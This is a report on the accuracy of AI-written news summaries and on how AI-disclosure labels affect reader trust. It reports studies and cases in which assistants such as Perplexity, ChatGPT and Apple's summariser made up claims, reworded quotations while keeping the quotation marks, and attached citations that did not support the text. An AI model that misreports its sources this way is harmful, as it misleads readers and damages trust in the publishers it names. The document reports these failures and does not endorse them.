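About a quarter of the 163 sentences were therefore harmless, or even improvements. The remaining 124 make up 14% of all the sentences. Xia and colleagues consider most of the inaccuracies minor. That is fair for many of the wording errors but less fair for the most common type, because in political news who said something often matters as much as what they said.

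Only about 1% of sentences contained a made-up claim. But the nine claims were in nine different summaries out of 90, so one summary in ten had one. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

Results for whole summaries look much worse than results for sentences. The articles fully supported 42.1% of Comet's summaries, 25.3% of Edge's and 12.1% of Chrome's, or about one in four overall. Comet ranks above Edge on this measure, but not when sentences are counted.

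The software company Vectara also counts whole summaries but reports far lower error rates. It gave models more than 7,700 articles, told them to use only the information in the text, and scored the results with its own hallucination detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then new, was at 13.6%. A publisher therefore can't assume a model with stronger reasoning will write more faithful summaries.

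The two sets of figures differ partly because Vectara's instructions were strict. Another reason is that its detector gives each summary one overall score and counts only low scores as hallucinations, while Xia and colleagues marked a summary down for a single loose sentence. Vectara's articles also included technical manuals. The company sells the detector, and its paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), cites the limitations of existing detection methods as a reason for developing another.

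Aggregators have a harder task than browsers in one way, because they combine several articles. *CoNewsReader* (2026) notes that models summarising several sources have trouble crediting statements to the right one and tend to neglect minority viewpoints. Many methods for reducing hallucinations don't address this problem. Those that have a model reason step by step were designed for single documents, according to *NTS-CoT*. A product like Kagi News, which none of these studies tested, is therefore probably wrong somewhat more often than the browser results suggest.

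### Answers from chatbots that search for news

A more widely quoted figure, that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They recruited 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Each question began by asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

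At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the total considerably because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems.

In the BBC's own tests, the share of AI assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The EBU and BBC don't seem to have repeated the international study by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

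Many of the failures came from finding sources, which an aggregator's model doesn't have to do. 42% of Gemini's answers didn't link to any specific article, and three of the four assistants produced links to pages that didn't exist. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster may also have caused errors, since Gemini often credited claims to that broadcaster without linking to it. The people rating the answers worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism.

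Xia and colleagues say their results support a less pessimistic view than such studies do. But the results differ partly because theirs are for single sentences and the others are for whole answers. Almost three-quarters of the browser summaries had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support, not far from the 81% of assistant answers with some issue. The studies used different standards, so these figures can't show which kind of product is more accurate.

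### How summaries go wrong

Some of the assistants' errors could easily occur in a feed summary, because the assistants had found the right article but misreported it. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The wrong order made the police look slower than they were, which the BBC's reviewer called "materially unfair".

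Models also merge statements from different people. Xia and colleagues describe how "A said X" and "B said Y" can become "A and B said X and Y". When models summarize several articles, they can merge separate events in the same way. Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. An aggregator faces this risk whenever its software groups a new report with an older one about a similar event.

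A model shortening a text can easily drop short phrases such as "according to" and "may have". For example, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview with a politician. Xia and colleagues found that when a summary was more fearful or negative than its article, the model had usually condensed the criticism and dropped the context that softened it. The study's accuracy score wouldn't detect this problem because it checks only what the summary includes, and every sentence in the summary may be accurate.

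Of the 1,053 answers from AI assistants that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. When a British union leader said that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts", Perplexity changed the phrase to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

Summaries of new articles are less likely to contain outdated facts, but a model can still add them from its training data. In 2025, ChatGPT referred to Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office. A feed summary could contain the same kind of mistake if the article gave only a politician's name and the model added the job title.

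### What a citation shows

A working link may support only part of a sentence, as with the *Ledger*'s headline and the claim about Eastmere's councillors. To check for this, someone has to read the linked article and compare it with the whole sentence. A model that writes citations the same way it writes the rest of its text doesn't make that comparison.

Yle's reviewers used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that don't support the claims they are attached to. For example, Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes the rule of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page didn't include that description. In an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The unused articles included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

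The assistants other than Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 15% to 24% of their answers. These figures are at best a rough guide to how well citations support the text, because they count answers rather than individual citations and include answers with no source. An aggregator should do better because its software controls the links, but it can still undermine them, as Kagi did when it cited "common knowledge".

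*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so few readers would discover a bad citation.

### Errors under a publisher's name

In December 2024, some iPhone users received a notification with the BBC's logo falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC hadn't reported this. Apple's summary feature had written the notification, using an AI model to condense one or more alerts into a few words.

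The programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood that the model was Apple's own, ran on the phone, and had about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for an LLM. He noted that the feature had turned a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested". He concluded that it was irresponsible to let an LLM summarize headlines without human review.

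Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* lists two more false alerts. One declared Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

The BBC complained to Apple. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders called on the company to remove the feature, according to ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended*. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, starting with a test version of iOS 18.3, and said it was working on improvements.

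Apple kept the summaries for other apps. Tom's Guide's *Apple scraps Apple Intelligence news feature in wake of false headlines* explains that Apple put them in italics to show that people hadn't written them. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* adds that Apple labelled the feature a beta test, warned that it could make mistakes, and let users turn it off from the lock screen.

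Italics mean little to someone who hasn't read the explanation, since publishers use them for many other purposes. The warning was clearer, but it wouldn't have helped much with the Mangione alert. A few-word notification gives readers no detail that might make them suspicious, and many people read notifications without opening the app. Apple's suspension of the news summaries was therefore more effective than labeling them.

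Google Discover's AI-written titles have caused similar problems. One reversed the news about a US drone ban. Each title describes a whole topic, so it may fit most of the articles in a group but contradict the one displayed. Readers saw Google's AI notice only if they tapped through, after they had already read the title.

In a BBC survey that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

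### Sixty claims a day

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole briefing. Suppose that a daily briefing has 12 stories with five factual claims each, or 60 claims in total. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99^60, or about 55%. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%.

If 2% of sentences contain an error, the chance of at least one error in a briefing rises to about 70%. These rates are realistic, since the browser study found made-up claims in about 1% of sentences and contradictions of the article in 2.5%. Even at 1%, someone who reads the briefing every day for a week has a 98% chance of seeing at least one error.

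Errors may not be independent, however. For instance, if the software mistakenly groups two events together, several claims in the same story can be wrong. If one error always made all five claims in a story wrong, a 1% error rate would give only an 11% chance of an error in the day's briefing (1 − 0.99^12). But the nine made-up claims that Xia and colleagues found were in nine different summaries, which suggests that the true figure is closer to 45%.

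Human editors make mistakes too. At an error rate of 0.5%, a briefing written by a person would contain an error on about one day in four. The fairest comparison would be to have people and models write briefings from the same articles and count the errors in each.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) also compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It used five collections of material, not all of it news, that included very long documents and groups of several documents. People rated the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence, so a reader who judges reliability by how smoothly a text reads could easily trust the less faithful summary.

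Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods to check individual claims against outside sources, and the human summaries again did better than the models'. On a collection of science texts, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers counted everything missing from the source as an error, because people had added useful background. Their scores recovered when the checks allowed for outside knowledge.

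This is good evidence that careful people still summarise more faithfully than models, but it doesn't give an error rate for a newsroom working to a deadline. An AI summary also usually repeats any mistakes in the articles it draws on, so the model's errors add to the reporters'. The correction to the title of Fauci's book was a rare exception.

A reader who knows that a model wrote the briefing doesn't need to distrust all 60 claims, because at a 1% error rate any one of them is very likely to be right. The reader can check only the few claims they plan to repeat or act on, and the kinds of sentence that models most often get wrong. These include statements credited to a group, quotations, explanations of someone's motives, and absolute words such as "never" where a reporter might have written "rarely". For an accusation against a named person, it is worth opening the source to confirm that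 it contains the accusation and isn't just about the same subject.

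## Does a label cost trust, and does being found out cost more?

In most experiments, labeling news as AI-produced lowers people's trust in it slightly, usually by a few percent of the rating scale. Trust probably falls further when a publisher is found to have used AI without saying so, but the best evidence for that comes from workplaces and may not carry over to news.

### The same text with and without a label

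The experiments share a basic design. Researchers show people the same text, add an AI label for a randomly chosen group, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the label is assigned at random, if the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) used articles written by software from HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up whose system generates news stories from other outlets' reports. Each of 1,483 Americans read one article, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. The byline was "Intelligent Press", an invented news organisation. Some people also saw a label above the text, adapted from HeyWire's description of its system.

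The label lowered readers' trust in the organisation. Those who saw it rated the organisation's trustworthiness at 5.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 among those who saw no label. Yet the two groups found the article itself about equally accurate and fair. The lower trust is still reasonable, since a person who sees nothing wrong with one story about *Barbie* may wonder how the same system would handle a criminal case.

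Toff and Simon also gave some people a list of links to the reports that the software had used. The list alone made no significant difference to trust, but the label lowered trust mainly among people who saw no list. This helps aggregators, which usually have the links already. The benefit to readers is less clear, because few of them will open the links, and the list could reassure them about a summary that misreports its sources.

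The label reduced trust most among people who already trusted the news and who knew most about how journalists work. It made little difference to people who distrust journalists, although Toff and Simon had expected that they might prefer a machine.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, run in 2023, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts and rated either how accurate each one was or how likely they would be to share it. Half the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of the 16. An AI label lowered the ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, while a label calling the headline false lowered them by 9.33. Participants were therefore warier of headlines labeled as AI-generated, but they didn't take the label to mean that a headline was false.

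The label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also lowered the ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the originals, so bad writing can't explain the lower ratings. These results weaken the argument that a label helps readers know what to check, because a label that lowers belief in true and false headlines alike makes readers more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

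In the second experiment, in March 2024, Altay and Gilardi told some participants in the United States and the United Kingdom what "AI-generated" meant. One group learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved the style. Another learned that a journalist had chosen the topic and the sources, and AI had written a first draft. The penalty disappeared in both groups. It remained in a third group, which learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Participants who got no explanation reacted like the third group, so they apparently assumed full automation.

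Altay and Gilardi consider that assumption unrealistic because large news organisations mostly use AI under supervision. But it is nearly true of an automated aggregator, which couldn't honestly use either of the explanations that removed the penalty unless it gave a journalist some of the work.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample. Its participants were 3,861 British adults from a panel that a polling company had recruited from randomly chosen addresses, whereas most of the other experiments used people who had signed up for online studies. In mid-2024, they read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in a layout resembling the BBC's website. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

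The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy. It had no significant effect on their support for the policy or on their concern about misinformation online.

Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made it less so. Their figures imply a penalty of about a quarter of a point without the explanation and less than a tenth of a point with it. They suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal, so the label was less of a shock.

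An older study is often cited as finding a much larger effect. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Longoni and colleagues tested labels on news in two experiments with more than 4,000 people. One of the researchers, Luca Cian, puts the fall in trust at 7 to 14 percentage points in an article for the business school UVA Darden. Altay and Gilardi report that perceived accuracy in the same research fell by only 1.9 points when people saw one kind of label, and by 3.63 points when they saw both "AI" and "human" labels. The two accounts presumably calculate the effect differently, so comparing them requires knowing what each figure is a percentage of.

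### Tests with working newsrooms

The experiments above used invented news organisations, or none. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes 2025 research with Benjamin Toff and ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms added disclosures to real stories they had made with some help from AI on tasks such as summarising and translating. A journalist had reviewed the AI's work every time. Each disclosure invited readers to answer a survey.

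Of those who answered, 42% said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. These figures show how some committed readers feel, but they don't measure the average effect of a label, because the survey had no comparison group and the question suggested that the disclosure should matter. The readers had also chosen to take part, and 30% thought newsrooms should never use AI.

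Trusting News and Toff therefore also ran two controlled experiments. The first had 3,995 participants and used an invented news organisation. Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents lowered trust by a small but statistically significant amount. Disclosing that AI had drafted the story also lowered trust on average, but not significantly. It seems unlikely that readers mind transcription more than drafting, so the order of these small effects may be partly due to chance.

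The second experiment is the most relevant to AI summaries. Its 2,008 participants saw real stories from USA Today and Swiss Info, under the outlets' own names and with links to their AI policies. Trust fell slightly when the disclosure was about an AI summary, though the drop could easily be due to chance, and hardly changed when it was about a translation.

This result gives an aggregator little reassurance. The summaries were lists of key points attached to an outlet's own article, whereas an aggregator summarizes other companies' reporting, and many people already knew the outlet. The researchers also divided the participants between two uses of AI and several positions for the disclosure, which left the groups too small to rule out a modest loss of trust.

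### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because of what the researchers asked. Toff and Simon found that a label lowered people's ratings of the organisation but not of the article's accuracy. Wang and colleagues, with more than twice as many people and a label that named ChatGPT, found that accuracy ratings fell too. Neither result refutes the other, because a reader can think a story is probably right and still trust its publisher less.

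Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. The messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as without one, although 92% of participants believed the labels. The label described the writer as an expert AI model trained in US policy, which is more flattering than "AI-generated". Readers can also judge an argument on its merits without trusting its source, which they can't do with a report that a bridge has closed, so trust in the source probably matters more for news summaries than for political arguments.

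Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested 433 people in China and found that an AI label made true science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. They suggest that readers see AI as objective, which helps a false claim that sounds factual. But the experiment used only eight posts, all about health or food, and Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in both true and false headlines. Until someone repeats the result with news, it is only a weak reason to avoid labels, though it does justify testing them on false summaries as well as true ones.

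Most of these findings are also dated. Toff and Simon posted their first version in December 2023, and Altay and Gilardi had finished by March 2024. Wang and colleagues, Gallegos and colleagues, and Lin and Zhang published more recently, but they all collected their data in 2024. At that time, according to a survey that Wang and colleagues cite, only 7% of people in the UK used ChatGPT every week. By 2026, about half of the people in the six countries that the Reuters Institute has tracked used an AI tool weekly.

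If unfamiliarity caused part of the penalty, as the British experiment suggests, the penalty should have shrunk since then. Trusting News found that people who used AI at least weekly reacted more favourably to disclosures, which gives this some support. But it also found that 31% of readers under 35 were "much less likely" to trust a story after seeing a disclosure, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over, even though the younger readers used AI more. The share of people comfortable with news made entirely by AI hasn't risen since 2024. Someone would have to repeat the older experiments to find out whether the penalty is now smaller.

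### When readers find out later

In all these comparisons, the people who see no label aren't told that an AI wrote the text before they answer the questions. Toff and Simon's unlabelled group, for example, gave "Intelligent Press" 5.9 out of 10 without knowing that it used AI. The experiments therefore compare disclosure with successful concealment. A publisher who concludes from them that honesty lowers trust is assuming that readers will never find out.

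In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told all the participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled, then showed one group AI headlines without labels. Those participants had no reason to suspect anything. But real readers can learn about undisclosed AI use from reporters, former employees and public code repositories.

An experiment more useful to publishers would have at least three groups. One would see the AI label while reading, one would never learn about the AI, and one would learn about it later from someone other than the publisher. Researchers could then ask all three how much they trusted the publisher. Ideally the third group would use the product for a few weeks before finding out, because people who rely on a news source may react differently from people who have read only one article.

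*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) examines a similar question outside the news, for people and organisations that used AI in their work. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, summarises the research, which included 13 experiments and more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

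These drops in trust look larger than the ones for news. Trust in "Intelligent Press" fell from 5.9 to 5.5, or about 7%. If the percentages are comparable, disclosure reduced trust in the professor by more than twice as much. This is probably because students expect a professor's own judgement of their essays, and few readers have a similar relationship with a news aggregator.

In the experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, people trusted someone most if they never heard that the person had used AI, less if that person told them, and least if somebody else did. Its abstract describes the effect of disclosure as "comparatively weaker than the effect of third-party exposure", and Ober quotes Schilke as calling exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

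The same order seems likely in news, because a reader who sees a label learns only that AI wrote the text, while a reader who finds out from a reporter also learns that the publisher didn't say so. The Hacker News commenters who accepted Kagi's use of AI but disliked its silence would not have trusted Kagi less because of a label.

The size of the difference in news is harder to guess. Someone who has read accurate summaries for months might decide that the product has proved itself and forgive the publisher, or they might feel foolish and wonder what else the publisher has hidden. The publisher's conduct must matter too. Kagi acknowledged the omission and changed its post within about a day, whereas a site that invented a NASA engineer has to explain a lie as well as the missing disclosure. The workplace experiments can't show how readers would treat either publisher.

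Schilke and Reimann tried to explain the penalty in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* They asked people in writing about AI use at work, then tested their explanation in an experiment. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. The person then seemed less committed to the job and less authentic, meaning that the work no longer seemed to reflect their own judgement, and this lowered trust.

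If this explanation carries over to news, publishers who have given readers the strongest impression of human work would lose most by disclosing AI. A newsletter advertised as written by local people depends heavily on seeming committed and authentic. An app that groups headlines has less to lose, because it has no personal voice and has always looked automated, which would make AI seem fairly typical of it.

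That might also explain why softer wording didn't help in the workplace. Trust still fell when people said AI had only proofread their work or a person had reviewed the AI's output, whereas a similar explanation removed the penalty for Altay and Gilardi's headlines. A designer's client is paying for that designer's own effort, so any use of AI may look like a shortcut. Someone reading a headline mainly wants to know whether it is true, and is more easily reassured by hearing that a journalist was involved.

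The closest evidence on how readers react when they discover undisclosed AI use in news concerns pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a working paper on the University of Warwick's website, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from the news site The Conversation. Some saw the original agency photograph, with or without a credit. Others saw a close imitation made with the image generator DALL·E, with or without an AI label. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter.

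On average, neither the AI image nor the labels made a significant difference to how many people wanted the newsletter, which was between 36.5% and 39.3% in each group. The researchers then asked people whether the image was AI-generated. Among those who answered correctly, people who had seen the AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter than people who had seen the photograph. Among those who answered wrongly, people who had seen the photograph were less likely to want it, by about the same margin. In both cases, people who believed they had seen an AI image wanted the newsletter less.

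This result may not be an effect of getting caught, because a low opinion of the article or site could have made people suspect the picture. The study randomly assigned which image people saw, but not whether they recognised it. People who already disliked the article or distrusted the site may have been readier to say that the picture was fake, and they answered that question only after deciding about the newsletter.

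Adena and colleagues tried to get around this by using the randomly assigned labels. Labelling the AI image made people more likely to say it was AI-generated. They estimated that people who came to believe this because of the label rated the site's quality lower. The estimated effect on newsletter requests was also negative, but too imprecise to rely on. This is fair evidence that believing an image is AI-generated lowers a reader's opinion of the outlet, and weaker evidence that it drives the reader away.

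The researchers told everyone the truth about the images at the end, after they had finished asking about the site. So they didn't learn how people felt about a publisher that had shown them an AI picture without saying so. They could have measured this with little extra work by asking the same questions again.

### Does hidden AI use make readers suspect human writing?

Readers who know that some publishers hide their use of AI may start to doubt text that a person wrote. Human writers would then lose some of their readers' trust because others did not disclose their use of AI.

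Adena and colleagues found that this kind of doubt was common with pictures. Of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, slightly more than the share who said so about the unlabelled AI image. Adding the photographer's credit reduced the figure only to 42.9%. Participants had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, but nearly half still answered that a real photograph on a reputable site was AI-generated.

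A label on one part of a page can also make readers suspect the rest. One participant who saw the label on the AI image wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." The text was a real article from The Conversation. A label that doesn't say which part it covers can therefore harm a writer who did nothing unusual.

Labels don't seem to cause wider distrust, though. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, people who saw AI labels on some headlines rated the unlabelled ones about the same as people who saw no labels at all. Their trust in the news didn't fall either. Wang and colleagues likewise found no increase in concern about misinformation. These studies give little support to the worry that labelling AI summaries will make readers doubt everything else a publisher puts out.

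These experiments don't answer whether exposing undisclosed AI use causes wider distrust. The nearest comparison is a study cited by Altay and Gilardi, in which telling people about deepfakes, realistic fake videos, made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. News that an outlet had secretly used AI to write its articles could have a similar effect, because readers would learn that unlabeled text may still come from a model. Seeing an AI label on one headline, by contrast, leads readers to expect that publishers label AI-written text.

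The harm to human writers could be considerable. Suppose a label lowers trust in a story by 4 points, and readers think any unlabelled story has a 50% chance of being AI-written. If they mark down unlabelled stories in proportion, even those written by people lose 2 points. Writers could try to regain those points by stating that they used no AI. But in Trusting News' first experiment, readers had the most confidence in both stories with such a statement and stories with no statement, so most readers in 2025 were apparently not yet marking down unlabelled stories.

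### A publisher's calculation

A publisher that cares only about its own reputation can compare the two risks with a little arithmetic. Let *d* be the trust it loses by disclosing its use of AI, *e* the trust it loses if someone exposes it, and *p* the probability of exposure. Disclosure costs *d* for certain. Silence costs nothing if the secret holds and *e* if it doesn't, so its average cost is *p* × *e*. Silence pays only when

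*p* × *e* < *d*, or in other words when *p* < *d* / *e*.

Suppose that disclosing AI use lowers trust by 4 points and being found out lowers it by 10. If the chance of being found out is below 40% (4 / 10), staying silent loses less trust on average.

A publisher might think that 40% is a comfortable margin, since hardly anyone investigates a news summary. But it has to keep the secret for every summary it publishes. If each one has a 0.1% chance of giving the publisher away, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one discovery in 1,000 summaries is

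1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Not disclosing would then lower trust by 6.3 points on average, compared with 4 for disclosing. The risk of being found out passes 40% at the 511th summary. A site that publishes 20 summaries a day would reach that number in less than four weeks.

These numbers are invented, though the 4 points are similar to the penalties in the news experiments, which were roughly 3% or 4% of the scale. The other two figures have no such support, because the news experiments didn't measure how much trust a publisher loses when it is found out, and nobody knows how many publishers have hidden their use of AI without being found out. The table shows how much the answer depends on these two figures. Its last column assumes the same 0.1% chance per summary.

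| Situation | *d* | *e* | Break-even chance of exposure | Summaries needed to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 10 | 40% | 511 |
| A list of sources removes most of the penalty for disclosure | 1 | 10 | 10% | 106 |
| Readers forgive a publisher that gets caught | 4 | 5 | 80% | 1,609 |
| Readers already suspect half of all unlabelled text | 2 | 8 | 25% | 288 |

In the last row, readers already mark down the publisher's unlabelled summaries by 2 points because they suspect an AI wrote them. Disclosure and exposure therefore each take away 2 points less than before. This makes silence a worse bet, because it protects less undeserved trust.

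The summaries' chances of being discovered aren't independent of one another. If nobody looks closely at a small site, it can publish 10,000 summaries as safely as ten, but once a reporter does, one odd summary can lead them to check the whole archive. For many publishers, the risk is probably lower than the formula gives until something draws attention to them. Growth draws attention, so a publisher becomes more likely to be exposed as it succeeds.

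Readers may also find out through staff. A newsroom can't keep its AI use from readers without telling its journalists about the policy, and any of them may object. According to UVA Darden, the editor-in-chief of Business Insider told staff in a memo that they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. The news outlet Status then reported it.

Someone who plans to run a site for six months, collect the advertising money and close it loses little if readers later find out that an AI wrote the text, so the risk of being found out gives them no reason to disclose it. That risk matters most to publishers that want readers to come back for years, and many of those have other reasons to disclose.

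Outsiders can change the result by raising *p*, the chance of being found out. In the University of Arizona's *being honest about using ai work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can get people to obey a disclosure rule if an organisation enforces it strictly, for instance with AI detectors. Enforcing a rule this way would be difficult for news summaries, because detectors are least reliable on short texts. Reporters who investigate invented authors and impossible output have probably done more than detectors to raise the risk of exposure.

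A silent publisher can also admit its use of AI before anyone discovers it, a choice the formula leaves out. Readers would still learn that it had kept quiet, but they would hear it from the publisher. The loss of trust might fall between *d* and *e*, and the longer the publisher waits, the more likely it is that somebody else will reveal it first.

This doesn't settle whether nondisclosure is ethical. If a publisher could be certain that nobody would ever find out, *p* would be zero and leaving off the label would always preserve more trust. But some readers would still mistake the summaries for an editor's work, and people who avoid AI text on principle would still be reading it. The publisher would keep the 4 points of trust only because readers didn't know how it produced the summaries.

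## What should a label say, and where should it appear?

A publisher that decides to disclose its use of AI must choose the label's wording, length and placement. Most readers ask for a detailed label, but in an experiment, people were less willing to subscribe to the publisher after reading one.

### One line or a paragraph

Pooja Prajod and seven colleagues recruited 40 people around a research institute's campus for their paper *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* Each person read 12 short articles in three sessions of four. Half were about politics and half about lifestyle, and ChatGPT had either lightly edited them or written new versions from published reports. Nobody saw a label in the first session. In the second and third, one group saw one-line labels and the other saw detailed ones.

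The one-line label on the articles that ChatGPT had written was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The one on the edited articles was vaguer, stating that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed labels, about 60 words long, listed what the AI had done and included an assurance that a person had reviewed the article, praise for the publisher's commitment to transparency and an email address for reporting errors.

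The researchers dropped six people who had missed or not read a label, which left 34.

| Measure | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

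One-line labels did not measurably reduce trust. Detailed labels reduced it only for lifestyle articles, although people usually worry more about AI in political news. The large fall in subscriptions involves very few people. The percentages imply that 18 people saw detailed labels, and four of them wanted to subscribe after the session of mostly AI-written articles. The unlabelled session always came first, so boredom or practice may explain some of the differences between it and later sessions.

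People had to spend a token to check a source, and they wrongly believed that their tokens were limited. Each token revealed only the source's logo and headline. In explaining their choices, more people cited curiosity about the topic (22) than trust (19), and eight had spent a token because they had reached the last article. The increase in checking therefore doesn't show that labels made people suspicious, though a label that leads readers to check sources is useful whatever their motive.

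The detailed labels differed from the short ones in several ways, so the experiment can't show which part put people off. It could have been the length, the self-praise or the list of tasks, which made even light editing sound like heavy use of AI.

*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports eye-tracking data from 30 of the participants. People spent about 19% longer looking at articles with one-line labels than at articles with detailed ones, even though the detailed labels gave them more to read. The researchers suggest that a brief label tells readers that AI was involved but not how, so they search the article for signs of it. This explanation fits the finding that the effect was strongest for the edited articles, which had the vague "extra layer" label. With groups this small, though, the people who saw detailed labels may just have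 happened to read faster. If the researchers are right, a one-line label may not need to be longer, only clearer, such as "AI wrote this summary".

### The labels readers proposed

Of the 34 participants who saw both versions, 22 preferred the detailed label and 11 preferred the single line. However, six people expected readers to skip the detailed labels, and some compared them to cookie banners.

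In *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, Prajod (2026) argues that newsrooms design labels around their own idea of responsible disclosure, without finding out how readers use them. A long label that everyone scrolls past could become a dark pattern, because the publisher would look open while readers learned nothing. Prajod acknowledges that studies haven't yet tested for this. The paper ends with a detailed statement of how the AI model Claude helped draft it, and Prajod asks whether such statements help readers of research either.

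Fifteen participants suggested some form of detail on demand, in which a short label opens into a longer one. This suits an aggregator, since its items are short and many people read them on phones. But the short label must itself mention AI, because an unexplained "i" icon would repeat the problem with Google Discover's hidden notice.

Another proposal was a bar showing the share of AI work, such as 70% human and 30% AI. It isn't clear what the percentages would measure. A model that changes one word in a hundred can reverse the meaning of a story. On a fully automated site, every bar would show 100% AI. Prajod and colleagues also cite earlier work in which different pictures of the same collaboration gave people different impressions of how much the AI had done.

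Some participants wanted a single notice for the whole outlet, which has the same weaknesses as a notice on an "about" page. Others suggested a seal for responsible AI use, like the ones on organic food, but that would need an inspector whom readers trust. A "no AI used" label would help publishers whose writers are all human, and an aggregator that mixes human and AI summaries could use it too.

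These ideas came from 34 people on one campus, most of them aged 25 to 34 and all familiar with AI. Prajod drew mock-ups of the designs but did not test whether readers notice or understand them.

### Choosing the words

Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider on the wording of labels. In October 2025, 415 Americans read a 120-word story about a clothing trend, laid out as either a Reuters article or a company's blog post. The label called it "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", and a footnote explained the terms. People rated the story's credibility on a seven-point scale at 5.0 when the label said "influenced", 4.4 for "assisted" and 3.9 for "generated". The wording did not significantly affect how credible they found Reuters or the company.

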